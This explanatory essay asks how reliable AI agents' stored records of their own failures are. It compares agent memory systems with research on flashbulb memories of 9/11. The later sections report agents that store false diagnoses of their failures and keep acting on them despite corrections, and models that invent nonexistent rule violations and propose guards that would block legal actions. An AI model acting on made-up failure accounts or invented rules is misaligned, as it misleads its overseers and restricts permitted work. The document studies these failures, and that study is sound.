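# How reliable are an AI agent's stored records of its own past failures?

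## How an agent records its failures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools or interacting with an environment. Many agents keep written notes about tasks that went wrong and read them before acting again. These notes can keep an agent from repeating a mistake, but a bad note can do harm for a long time because the agent has no other memory of the event.

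At each step, the model receives a text containing the task and what has happened so far, and it responds with an action, such as a web search, a terminal command or a click on a page. Ordinary software carries out the action and appends the result to the text. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The unedited record of a run (the task, each action, each result and the outcome) is its raw log. Research papers usually call it a trajectory, as the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* does (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

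The model itself learns nothing from the run, because its knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and using the model doesn't change them. Developers can train a model further, but it is hardly practical to do so after every failed task, and Hu and colleagues give this as the reason agents need a memory outside the model. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same code for a week. Without stored memory, it has to relearn its way around the files every Monday, and it retries the fix that broke the build on Friday.

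A model with fixed weights can still use information about a past failure if software copies it into the model's input. For example, a sentence about Friday's crash can be saved in a file and added to the input on Monday. A failure record is any stored text that reports a failed attempt, explains it or advises what to do differently. Records may be kept in a simple text file or a database with a search index, and a person can usually read them. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen rules that a model wrote from an agent's attempts to answer questions with the help of Wikipedia. One rule is to "consider that the answer might be in the observations already made" after several failed searches. This is sensible advice, but a reader cannot tell from it which questions the agent got wrong, or how many.

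### From one timeout to a rule

Take an invented case. An office agent has to export the March invoices as a CSV file, a plain-text table. The export server is busy for a few seconds, the call times out, and the agent gives up. A second call would have worked. The raw log looks like this:

```
LOG 0412, 3 April
task      export March invoices as CSV
09:14:02  export(table="invoices", month="March", format="csv")
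09:14:32  error: timeout after 30 s
09:14:35  agent ends the run
outcome   failure
```

This record is the best evidence anyone will have about the failure, but it is already incomplete. It contains one timeout, no retry and no sign that the server was busy. The last line, which gives the outcome, can also be wrong. When no person or program checks the result, another model often decides whether the run counts as a failure, and its verdict enters the record as fact.

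Next comes the diagnosis. A model reads the log and writes a reflection, its own account of why the attempt failed:

> The export failed because the invoice table was too large for the CSV format.

The log did not contain a cause for the failure, so the model had to supply one. Table size is a decent guess, but the reflection doesn't mark it as a guess, and reflections can be plainly false.

From the reflection the model draws a lesson, a general rule for later tasks:

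> CSV export fails on large tables. Export them one week at a time.

A general rule has to leave out some details. This one left out the date and the number of failures, so "failed once" became "fails".

After some weeks the store holds many lessons, and a model rewrites several of them into fewer, more general ones. This is consolidation. Some systems do it as they go along, while *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains a model to do it offline, as a job of its own. Suppose the store also contains a complaint that PDF exports lose their column headings. The merged record might read:

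> The export tool is unreliable. Copy tables by hand.

Each of the two lessons was about one format, but the new record is about the whole tool. Nobody exported anything between the old wording and the new one, so no new evidence justifies the change. This kind of change is called drift. Rewriting can also lose information. Du describes how a rare but vital instruction, such as never to call a production database directly, may survive the first summary and be gone by the third.

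In May the agent gets a new task, to export a list of forty suppliers. Before it starts, software searches the store for records that resemble the task and places the best match in the input. This step is retrieval:

> From past experience: The export tool is unreliable. Copy tables by hand.

The agent retrieves the record with its wording intact but applies it to the wrong task. Similarity search matches text by topic, so it returns a warning about large tables for a table of only forty suppliers. The agent can't notice the mismatch because consolidation removed the remark about size. The new heading, "past experience", also suggests more evidence than one timeout and one complaint.

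In the last step, the agent acts on the record and copies forty rows by hand. It could have done otherwise, because, as *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out about such systems in general, whatever comes out of the store is only an input to a model that still decides each step. But an agent that follows the advice finishes the task, slowly, and the run counts as a success. Because the agent does not retry the export tool, the store gains no evidence against the record. Du describes a feedback loop here, in which actions determine what goes into the store and the store shapes later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

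A more careful record was possible from the start:

> 3 April: one CSV export timed out after 30 seconds. Not retried. Cause unknown. See log 0412.

The final sentence gives the record's provenance, a link to the raw log or source it came from. In May, a person or model checking the record's accuracy can follow that link and find a single call.

### Five systems

Systems differ in which of these steps they carry out and in whether they store failed runs at all. The practice of writing reflections goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), in which a model reads the log of a failed attempt and a pass-or-fail signal, then writes a reflection in the first person. The agent tries the same task again with the last one to three reflections in its input. It writes reflections only after failures and uses each one only for the task that produced it. On a set of Wikipedia questions,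 adding reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over just showing the agent its latest log. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reuses this design with a limit of three stored reflections.

Zhao and colleagues wanted lessons that carry over to other tasks. Their agent practices on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. A model then compares failed and successful runs of the same task, looks through batches of successes, and edits a numbered list of rules. Each new rule starts with a score of two, which rises when the model endorses or edits the rule and falls when it disagrees. A rule that reaches zero is deleted. The model is told not to mention the trials, which is why the rule about observations already made doesn't say what happened in the trials behind it. All the test environments were deterministic (the same action in the same situation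 always has the same result), so a chance failure like the timeout could not happen.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores successful routines, called workflows. Each workflow has a short description and a series of steps, with placeholders for specific details, so "dry cat food" is replaced by a placeholder for a product name. When the agent learns during use, an evaluator model judges every run, and the system stores workflows only from runs judged successful. It therefore keeps no failure records, though a failed run that the evaluator mistakes for a success can later be recommended as a procedure.

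Two systems from 2025 learn from both successes and failures. In *ReasoningBank*, by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, the model behind the agent also judges each finished run, without access to the right answer, and writes up to three items about it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content. The system adds new items to its store and never removes old ones. It keeps the original run in the same file as the items, so each item can be traced to its source, but the agent's input contains only the titles and content.

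*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among a Generator that attempts tasks, a Reflector that draws lessons from successes and errors, and a Curator that turns the lessons into short bullets. Ordinary code merges the bullets into the store. Each bullet has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it helped and how often it did harm. This design is meant to avoid the loss of information that can occur when a model rewrites the entire store. In an earlier system that did so at every step, one rewrite shrank the store from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no store.

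### Four meanings of "reliable"

Someone who asks whether a failure record is reliable may want to know any of four things:

1. Did the failure happen as the record describes it?
2. Is the cause right?
3. Does the stated confidence, meaning how certain the wording sounds, fit the evidence?
4. Does using the record improve later results? The comparison here is with a no-memory baseline, the same agent on the same tasks with nothing from the store in its input.

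In the survey, Du similarly lists utility and faithfulness as separate goals and warns that outdated or made-up memories can be worse than none.

A failure record can be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, "The export timed out on 3 April because the table was too large" might be right about the event but wrong about the cause. Adding "possibly" before "because" wouldn't make the guess more accurate, but it would express a level of confidence that fits a single unexplained timeout. "Retry an export that times out" may be the most useful of the three notes, even though it doesn't report an event.

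Shinn and colleagues reproduce a record that helped an agent even though it gave the wrong cause for a failure. The agent had to use a desk lamp to examine a mug in a simulated room that it knew only through text. It picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch the lamp on, without success. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp. On the next attempt it again took the mug first, but this time it switched on the lamp at desk 1 and succeeded. Judging by the log, the order didn't matter, and the first attempt failed because the agent was at the wrong desk. The reflection probably still helped because it also mentioned that the lamp was on desk 1.

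A whole store can also be useful despite errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge correctly labeled only 72.7% of a set of online-shopping tasks as successes or failures. The agent still completed 49.7% of the tasks, compared with 39.0% for the no-memory baseline, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. Zhang and colleagues had a model write deliberately harmful reflections. When one in every five updates was harmful, accuracy on a test of labeling financial documents was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for the undisturbed store and 70.7% for the baseline. Accuracy fell below the baseline, to 66.7%, only when every update was harmful. These figures are averages over many records, so they don't show that the false ones helped. It seems likelier that good records outweighed them.

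An agent's reflections can also lower its performance. When Zhao and colleagues let the model see the agent's reflections while it wrote its rules, success on the Wikipedia questions was 29%, compared with 39% without the reflections and 28% for an agent with no rules. They suspect that invented content in the reflections misled the model. Zhang and colleagues also ran their system on the financial labeling test as a stream of tasks, updating the store after each one. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when the correct answers were available for reflection, but fell to 67.3% when they weren't. On a second financial test, the store raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the answers, so how well a store works despite bad feedback seems to depend a good deal on the task.

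An accurate record can also fail the fourth test if the agent receives it during the wrong task or alongside too many other records. In the shopping tasks, giving the agent notes from four past tasks instead of one lowered its success rate from 49.7% to 44.4%. The record's format also matters. Ouyang and colleagues found that adding failed runs raised their own system's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. It lowered the success rate of Agent Workflow Memory from 44.4% to 42.2%, and that system's format suits routines worth repeating.

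Stated confidence gets the least attention in these five systems. The scores in ExpeL and the counters in Agentic Context Engineering come closest to tracking it, but an ExpeL score goes up even when the model only rewords a rule, and a bullet in Agentic Context Engineering can be marked helpful even if its account of the original failure is false. The headline results for all five systems are success rates or accuracies, which measure only usefulness, so a system can score well even if many of its stored explanations are wrong.

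## What people remember of 11 September 2001

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people's confidence in a memory matches its accuracy. Much of this work concerns flashbulb memories, which are vivid memories of the circumstances in which a person learned of a shocking event. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, such a memory might include the kitchen they were standing in and the radio that was on. The number of hijacked planes isn't part of it, because that is a fact about the attack itself.

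The psychologists Roger Brown and James Kulik introduced the term "flashbulb memory" in 1977, after asking people how they had heard that President Kennedy had been shot. According to Craik and Jacoby's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, almost everyone could say, and Brown and Kulik concluded that a special mechanism in the brain might be responsible. They had no earlier accounts to check the answers against. Both men also wrote about their own flashbulb memories with complete confidence, and Day and Ross (2014), in *Predicting confidence in flashbulb memories*, suspect that this helped persuade the two men that such memories are accurate.

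Another psychologist, Ulric Neisser, had a flashbulb memory that was wrong. For many years he remembered listening to a baseball game on the radio in December 1941 when an announcer broke in with news of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The memory was so vivid that he didn't question it until he realized that nobody broadcasts baseball games in December.

### Asking twice

Neisser could catch his mistake because baseball is played only part of the year. Most mistakes about where someone was sitting can't be checked this way, so researchers use a test-retest method. They ask people about their circumstances soon after the event, ask the same questions months or years later, and compare the answers.

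Neisser and Nicole Harsch studied how well people remembered hearing about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The next morning, first-year university students wrote down how they had heard the news and answered questions about details such as the time, the place and what they were doing. They did so again two and a half years later. Judges then scored how well each student's two reports agreed, on a scale from 0 to 7. According to Craik and Jacoby, the mean score was 2.95, and 11 of the 40 students scored 0 because they had changed every answer, yet they were still highly confident.

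Neisser and Harsch (1992), in *Phantom flashbulbs*, open with a student they call RT. In 1988 she recalled sitting in her dorm room with her roommate, watching television, when a news flash came on. She rated her confidence five out of five for how she heard, where she was, what she was doing, who was with her and how she felt. In her other account, she was in a religion class when some people walked in talking about the explosion, and she went to her room to watch the television coverage only after class.

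The researchers interviewed the students a third time in 1989. Harsch (2010), in *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales*, later analyzed their explanations of why their stories had changed. The students thought the changed versions better reflected the gist of the experience and better matched the picture in their minds, whether or not those versions were accurate.

The method is limited because it measures consistency, not accuracy. Nobody filmed RT on the day of the explosion, and Curci and Conway (2013) question whether anyone can objectively assess such private circumstances. If two accounts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but both could be wrong even if they agree. Researchers presume the first account is more accurate because it was given sooner after the event.

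### Ten years of surveys

The longest test-retest study of flashbulb memories is by Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*. They recruited people in several American cities between 17 and 21 September 2001 and sent follow-up surveys after 11, 35 and 119 months. (The abstract gives 25 months for the third survey, but the text gives 35, which fits the survey's date of August 2004.) Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four, and the main results come from them. They were mostly white women, and about half were students at the time of the attack, so they don't represent the American public.

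Each survey asked the same six questions about personal circumstances:

- how the person first learned of the attack
- where they were
- what they were doing
- how they felt
- whom they first communicated with about it
- what they were doing immediately before

Coders sorted every answer into a category, such as "radio" or "TV". A later answer scored 1 if its category matched the first survey's and 0 if it didn't. A person's consistency score was the average over the six questions. This scoring is fairly lenient, since a vague answer could earn the same point as a precise one.

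After 11 months the average score was 0.63, meaning that about 63% of the answers matched and a typical person had changed a little over two of the six. Fewer than a third of the participants had changed one answer or none. The score fell by another 0.07 by the third survey, then rose by 0.03 by the fourth, a rise that could be chance. Hirst and colleagues describe this as rapid forgetting in the first year followed by a levelling off. However, the drop between the second and third surveys was also statistically significant, so the curve is flat only from the third year. The surveys can't show when in the first 11 months most of the change took place.

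Participants rarely left a question unanswered when their memory had changed. After ten years, 99.5% of them still answered at least five of the six questions. A researcher who asked only once, as Brown and Kulik did, would have concluded that nearly everyone still had the memory.

Half of the questionnaires also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Hirst and colleagues compared ratings from people who happened to receive this version more than once, and found averages between 4.23 and 4.63, with no significant change over the years. In the last survey, 87% of those who gave ratings averaged 4 or more. There was almost no correlation (0.07) between a person's confidence and their consistency.

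Ten years after the attack, people who had lived in New York City at the time were more confident in their memories than everyone else, but no more consistent. Their confidence ratings averaged 4.63, compared with 4.31 for the others, and their consistency scores were 0.58 and 0.61 respectively. One explanation Hirst and colleagues offer is that New Yorkers feel they ought to remember such a day well, and rate their memories accordingly. Strength of emotion, personal loss, attention to the news and how much people talked about the attack didn't predict consistency either.

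### Which errors get corrected

The same surveys asked about public facts, such as how many planes were involved and where President Bush was at the time. The researchers could check the accuracy of these answers directly. The table compares the answers about three of these facts with the answers about personal circumstances.

| | First survey | 11 months | 35 months | 119 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
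| Personal circumstances: match with first survey | – | 63% | about 56% | about 59% |
| Number of planes: correct | 95% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| Bush's location: correct | 90% | 60% | 85% | 83% |
| United named as one of the airlines | 86% | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Almost every account of the attack mentions the planes, and people who got the number wrong in one survey usually had it right in the next. Memory for the president's location, a more peripheral detail, got much worse in the first year and then recovered, which forgetting alone can't explain. Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11* had come out three months before the third survey. It included a long shot of Bush in a classroom just after an aide told him about the attack. Among people who saw the film, correct answers rose from 59% to 90%. They also rose among people who hadn't seen it, from 62% to 80%, perhaps because newspapers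 and television discussed the scene widely.

A second film, *United 93*, had a narrower effect. It appeared in 2006, between the third and fourth surveys. The share of its viewers who named United as one of the airlines rose from 59% to 76%, while the share among everyone else stayed just above half. But only 29 participants had seen the film, and the rise was not quite statistically significant. People who had followed the coverage more closely or talked more about the attack also remembered the facts somewhat better after ten years. These correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.20), and people interested in the subject might simply have both talked about it more and remembered it better.

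Films about the attack can't correct a person's memory of where she was when she heard about it. In the first survey, one participant said she had been in the kitchen making breakfast. A year later she said she had been in her dorm room folding laundry, and in the next two surveys she said she had been ironing there. Another participant first said she had learned of the attack from the *Today Show*, but in all three later surveys she said she had heard from a girl who came into her room. Hirst and colleagues found that a changed answer about personal circumstances was more likely to be repeated in the next survey than to return to the original, especially if the person had already repeated it. In the final survey, 43% of mismatched answers repeated a mismatch from the previous survey.

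The rest, more than half, were new or had changed again, so the errors were only partly stable. The same project's three-year results, which cover more people, also show many answers changing again. About 40% of the answers that had changed by the second survey stayed the same in the third, 28% went back to the original version, and 32% changed to something else.

Whether a correction is available also seems to matter more than whether the memory is personal or public. Before the film, only 11% of the people who had Bush's location wrong corrected themselves by the next survey, while 46% repeated the mistake. Around the film's release, 65% corrected it and 31% repeated it. Over the following seven years, as the discussion died down, repetition became more common than correction again. When nobody mentions a public fact, people's mistakes about it persist much as their mistakes about private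 ones do. Outside sources also help only if they are right. Hirst and colleagues point to experiments in which inaccurate historical films gave viewers false memories.

### An everyday event for comparison

People also forget much of what happens on ordinary days. The ten-year study didn't collect ordinary memories of the same age for comparison, so it can't show whether flashbulb memories are any different.

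For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003), Talarico and Rubin asked 54 students at Duke University on 12 September 2001 how they had heard about the attacks. They also asked each student to describe an everyday event from the preceding few days, such as a party or an evening of studying, and to give it a short label that would serve as a reminder at the second session. They split the students at random into three groups of 18, which came back after 1, 6 or 32 weeks. Each student attended only two sessions, so the 32-week group had no extra practice from sessions in between.

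Two raters counted the details in each account that were consistent with the student's first version and those that weren't. A change from "a friend" to "Sue" counted as consistent, but a change from "Mike" to "Sue" did not. Over time, the number of consistent details fell and the number of inconsistent ones rose, with the same pattern for both kinds of memory. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference, but there was no sign of one.

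Over time, the students gave the everyday memory lower ratings for vividness, for their sense of reliving the event and for their belief that it had happened as they remembered, while their ratings of the flashbulb memory stayed high. Talarico and Rubin (2007), in *Flashbulb memories are special after all; in phenomenology, not accuracy*, found the same pattern over a year. In *Flashbulb Memory*, an encyclopedia entry reviewing the field, Talarico (2024) says that flashbulb memories contain about the same level of error as other memories of one's own life, but last longer, are more vivid and are believed more firmly.

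This makes everyday memories more trustworthy than flashbulb memories in one respect. People become less sure of an everyday memory as it loses details, and their doubt is a useful warning that they don't get with a flashbulb memory.

The 2003 study also has some clues about where the extra belief comes from. Students who felt at the first session that they remembered the moment, rather than just knowing it had happened, tended to believe more strongly in their memory later. So did those who had already thought and talked about it more. Neither group's memories were measurably more consistent. Talarico and Rubin connect this with earlier research in which people treated perceptual detail as a sign of accuracy and a few trivial details made a spoken report seem more accurate to others.

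### The case for the defense

Other researchers found much more stable memories of the same day. Kvavilashvili, Mirani and colleagues interviewed 124 British adults by telephone in September 2001 and again in the summers of 2003 and 2004 (*Consistency of flashbulb memories of September 11 over long delays*, 2009). Participants described in their own words how they had heard the news and then answered five questions. The researchers found major distortions in only 9% of the descriptions in 2003 and 7% in 2004. On the 0-to-7 scale from the Challenger study, the average scores were 5.15 and 4.88, far above the 2.95 of Neisser and Harsch's students.

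Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a description counted as a major distortion only if it got at least two things wrong, such as the activity and the source of the news. About another quarter of the descriptions contained a minor distortion. If these and the two people who could not remember are included, roughly a third of the descriptions in 2003 no longer agreed with the original.

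The choice of questions also affects the scores. Hirst and colleagues asked people how they had felt, and answers to that question are especially likely to change, but leaving it out raises their ten-year score only to 0.65. Kvavilashvili and colleagues think their results differ from those of the Challenger study mainly because of the events themselves. There is no agreed threshold for consistency, so, as they point out, one researcher could cite 85% as proof that flashbulb memories are special and another could cite it as proof that they aren't.

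They also give a more charitable explanation of the errors, which goes back to Neisser and Harsch. People hear the news of a great public event many times that day, and may later recall one of those occasions but mistake it for the first. One man said on 12 September that a departmental secretary had told him. Two weeks later he repeated this and added that he had bumped into a colleague on the stairs right afterwards. By 2003 he remembered the colleague as the person who had told him. This explanation would also fit RT's memory, since she did watch the coverage in her room that day.

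If this is right, the parts of a distorted memory are often true and only their order is wrong. The original memory may also survive. Of the 11 people with major distortions in 2003, six told the same distorted story a year later and one told a different one, but four moved back toward their original accounts. One social worker said in 2004 that he remembered both a friend telling him at the office and finding out while he was riding his scooter.

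People in this study who were surer of their answers were also slightly more consistent in 2004. The psychologist Christopher Chabris said in a 2011 report by the University of Illinois News Bureau that confident eyewitnesses are right more often than hesitant ones, though still wrong about 30% of the time. The confidence ratings in the ten-year study came 11 months or more after the attack, when people had already had many chances to retell the story. A near-zero correlation that late doesn't mean that confidence is uninformative when a person gives their first account.

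Recent work still has trouble distinguishing accurate memories from convincing ones. Aizpurua Sanz, Migueles Seco and Unibaso-Markaida (2025), in *Flashbulb memories for the declaration of the COVID-19 alarm state*, surveyed 112 people in Spain about how they had learned of the lockdown in March 2020. They surveyed them once, between one and two months after the announcement. They scored each answer for detail, giving two points for "blue sweatpants and a grey hoodie" and one for "sportswear", and collected a confidence rating for each answer. This design can show that people have detailed memories and believe them, but it can't show whether those memories are accurate without a second survey or another source.

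### From memory to stored text

A person who reads an agent's failure record without the raw log is in the same position. The record may be specific and confidently worded, but neither quality is a reason to think it is right. A reader who has the log is better off than any of these psychologists, who had to use a person's first account as a stand-in for the truth. Even an incomplete log doesn't depend on anyone's recollection.

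Errors in an agent's records could also persist for the same reasons as errors in people's memories. An agent's explanation of its own failure resembles a private circumstance, since nobody else is likely to write about it. The invoice agent could have corrected its error by trying the export tool again, much as Moore's film corrected people's memories. People also confuse one real occasion with another, and a model might make a similar mistake during consolidation, when it can combine two real problems into a false conclusion.

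Other findings about human memory don't apply to stored text, which has no emotion and doesn't fade. People typically forget quickly at first, and then the loss levels off. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, trace this finding to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s memorized lists of meaningless syllables and lost about half of each list within an hour. They reject the idea that memories simply decay over time, but whatever the cause, a person's memory can change without anyone deciding to change it. Some researchers also propose that recalling a memory makes it changeable until the brain has stored it again, a process called reconsolidation. Reading a file doesn't change it. If no program, model or person edits a note, its wording will be the same after 119 months as on the first day, though it may be out of date if someone has since repaired the export tool.

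The survey participants rated how confident they felt, whereas the confidence expressed in an agent's record comes from whichever model or person worded it last.

None of these flashbulb studies asked people about their own failures. Someone recalling an exam they failed may have reasons to remember it favorably that don't apply to news they heard on the radio. The studies therefore don't show whether a model understates the agent's mistakes when it explains a failed run.

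The comparison suggests a hypothesis in three parts, which the later cases can test:

1. A stored failure record changes only when something rewrites it, so every false statement in it dates from the first writing or from a later rewrite.
2. Neither step reliably makes the wording more cautious when the evidence is thin or has been lost.
3. An error stays in the store until something outside it, such as the raw log or a fresh attempt at the task, leads to a correction.

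The first part is close to a truism, but it helps an investigator know where to look. The other two could be false. We would have evidence against the second if records became more tentative as they lost supporting evidence, and against the third if rewriting regularly removed errors without access to logs or new results.

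## False diagnoses and invented failures

A reflection can be wrong when a model first writes it, before anyone shortens it or merges it with others. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found many such reflections in the published logs of Reflexion, which retries a failed task after each reflection. The agent in these logs ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. It had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home that it explored by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1". When a command had no effect, the simulator replied "Nothing happens."

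In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about its failures at this task, all of them about a tomato and a microwave. The simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, so the agent's input included both the mug and the tomato, but the agent kept going after the tomato. Dixit and colleagues use the term "memory confabulation" for cases where an agent stores a false diagnosis and keeps acting on it despite evidence against it. They take the word "confabulation" from psychology, where it describes people mistaking something they imagined for something they observed.

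The agent's error is worse than people's false memories of where they were when they heard about the 11 September attacks. Those people rarely encountered anything that could correct them, whereas the agent received the correction before every attempt. Information from outside the memory store may be necessary to remove an error, but it wasn't enough in this case.

The way software labels a record may affect whether a model challenges it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave nine models a wrong claim in identical words and changed only its label. The models rarely pointed out the error when the claim was labeled as their own earlier thought, but did so much more often when it was labeled as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Developers might therefore benefit from presenting an agent's reflections as outside material. The relabeling didn't make final answers more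 accurate, though, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

### Counting repeated reflections

Dixit and colleagues also wanted a way to find stuck agents from the logs alone, and they chose to measure how often an agent repeats itself. Their Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) is a simple fraction:

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections after the first)

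Two reflections count as near copies if a text-comparison program gives them a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. Suppose the invoice agent had failed five times and written these reflections:

1. The table was too large for CSV. I will export it by week.
2. The table was too large for CSV. I will export it by month.
3. I forgot to log in. I will log in before I export.
4. I forgot to log in. I will log in before the export.
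5. The server may have been busy. I will try the same call again.

The second reflection is nearly a copy of the first (similarity about 0.92), and the fourth is nearly a copy of the third. The third and fifth are new. Two of the four later reflections are therefore copies, so the RRR is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or higher, so this one would just qualify, even though the agent considered three causes and ended with the right one.

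In the ALFWorld logs, 50 of the 134 tasks led to at least one reflection, and 16 of those 50 had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections for these 16 tasks named the object in the task, such as the mug. Sometimes the agent had replaced the entire task, as with the tomato, and sometimes it had the right destination but the wrong object.

Checking for the object's name is a crude test. A reflection such as "I should have opened the drawers first" could be correct without naming the object, and one that mentions the mug could still blame the wrong action. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. However, leaving out the object's name can't explain 14 reflections about a tomato.

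The RRR also rose with the number of attempts a task took (correlation of 0.81). Tasks with frozen memories took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. Repeating a false diagnosis may well prolong a failure, but hard tasks also produce more failures, which give the agent more chances to repeat a reflection.

### Taking the memory away

To find out which it was, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks, allowing up to ten attempts at each and wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. If the false reflections had been holding the agent back, it should have done better without them. It solved two tasks in one attempt each, where the original agent had needed 7 and 8, and failed the other 14. The researchers conclude that memory held the agent back on the two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for the model.

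Even the two rescued tasks are weak evidence. The original agent failed them on its first attempt, when its memory was also empty. The difference could be due to luck or to a change in the model OpenAI supplied under the same name. Every other rerun also solved both tasks within two attempts, including the reruns in which the agent could keep reflections. A better test would run the agent many times both with and without memory, on the same version of the model.

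| Rerun of the 16 tasks | Reflections naming the right object | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory wiped | – | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, reflection must quote the failed step | not reported | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by a program | 134 of 156 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 142 of 142 | 2 |

The 14 failures are also hard to interpret. Dixit and colleagues state that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but they also list how many attempts it needed for each, and twelve of those numbers are below ten. If the list is right, the original agent solved ten of the 14 supposedly too-hard tasks within the limit, despite its false reflections. In that case, those ten tasks weren't beyond GPT-3.5, and the rerun failed on them for some other reason.

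GPT-4o-mini, a newer OpenAI model, named the right object in every reflection, so the strangest error in the old logs seems to be a weakness of an older model. But it solved only the same two tasks. In one task, it typed the numbered advice from its reflections into the simulator as if it were a command, nine attempts in a row. Its average RRR was 0.53, not far below the 0.64 of GPT-3.5. A high RRR therefore shows that an agent is repeating itself, but someone still has to check whether what it repeats is false.

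### What a pass/fail signal leaves out

Dixit and colleagues attribute false diagnoses to the feedback the agent receives. If it learns only that it failed after thirty actions, any of those actions could be at fault, or the fault could lie in an action it never took. The prompt still requires an explanation, so the model writes a plausible one. Programming tasks usually come with unit tests, small checks that run the code on a known input. A failed test shows which input gave the wrong result, which leaves far fewer possible explanations.

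The logs from other kinds of task partly support this. With unit tests, 4 of 23 programming problems had frozen memories, compared with 16 of 50 household tasks and 55 of 67 online-shopping tasks with pass/fail feedback. But these tasks differ in many other ways, and unit tests didn't always help. On one programming problem, the agent gave almost the same diagnosis in nine reflections without working out which input sent its code into an endless loop. In the shopping tasks, more than half of the repeated reflections described the mistake ("I clicked the wrong item") but gave no reason for it.

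Poor feedback also can't explain the tomato error. Pass/fail feedback is a good explanation for a model naming the wrong cause of a failure, but here the model got the task itself wrong, even though the log stated which object the task was about.

To fix this, the researchers took part of the diagnosis away from the model. A short program searched the log for commands that the agent had repeated or that had received the reply "Nothing happens". The reflection prompt then included these commands, the text of the task, and an instruction not to "invent your own interpretation". The share of reflections naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, since the new prompt restated the task and asked for exact object names.

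The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks this way, one more than without memory. The additional task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The original agent had started by searching places from a different room layout, and the list of failed commands apparently got it to look for another lamp. But the program can only report which command failed, so the model still has to work out why.

On four programming problems with frozen memories, a similar program extracted the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after this change. It failed one problem it had previously solved, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to the new prompt disrupting an approach that worked. It newly solved another on the first attempt, before it had written any reflection, so that success can't be credited to the method.

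### A failure that could not have happened

The agent in the ALFWorld logs had failed, but *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when nothing has gone wrong. In the systems it studies, a model reads an agent's logs and proposes guards, which are pieces of software that repair or block the agent's actions. The model gives a one-sentence reason for each proposal. This sentence serves as a failure record because it reports a failure and recommends a response.

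The logs came from a made-up game on a board with columns A to D and rows 1 to 4. Each game had four moves, each tagged as legal or illegal. The researchers defined three kinds of failure: a garbled move, a move off the board, and illegal castling (the chess move that shifts king and rook together). The program that generated the moves could only produce a letter and a digit, such as B2, so castling could appear only if the researchers inserted it by hand. A second program checked for all three kinds of failure by reading each record's fields directly, so no model's opinion affected the verdict.

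Each model received twelve games and four guards to choose from. One guard repaired garbled moves, one blocked moves off the board, and one added notes that had no effect. The fourth supposedly blocked any "special-rule violation" but actually blocked only illegal castling. Most conditions had 60 runs, twelve from each of five models.

| Games and instructions | Runs that chose the special-rule guard |
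|---|---|
| Illegal castling inserted by hand | 60 of 60 |
| All moves legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, some squares repeated by chance | 15 of 60 |
| All legal, repeated squares planted | 13 of 60 |
| All legal, another planted pattern (same column, diagonal or corners) | 0 of 180 |
| Repeated by chance, plus a note that the rules are complete | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated by chance, instructions don't mention failures | 0 of 60 |

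In the 15 runs, the models invented a rule. In one set of games the agent had played B2 three times in a row, and GLM-5.1 wrote that this broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and each of those moves was tagged as legal. The guard did no harm, because it never detected any castling to block. If the same sentence were given to the player as a lesson, it would rule out legal moves.

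GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 inventions in its 12 runs. Qwen3.7-Max had three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had one, and the other two models had none. Three models added later produced two inventions in 36 runs. The 25% rate therefore mostly reflects one model and doesn't apply to models in general.

The last three rows of the table show that the inventions depended on three conditions. The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule, and many board games do forbid playing on an occupied square or repeating a position. The model also had to be unsure whether it knew all the rules, since the inventions stopped when one sentence told it that the legality tags covered everything. Finally, the instructions had to presuppose failures. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the model that it would see "failing games" and should remove the failures. When they called them "logged games" and asked for whatever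 guards the evidence warranted, the model did not choose the guard in any run.

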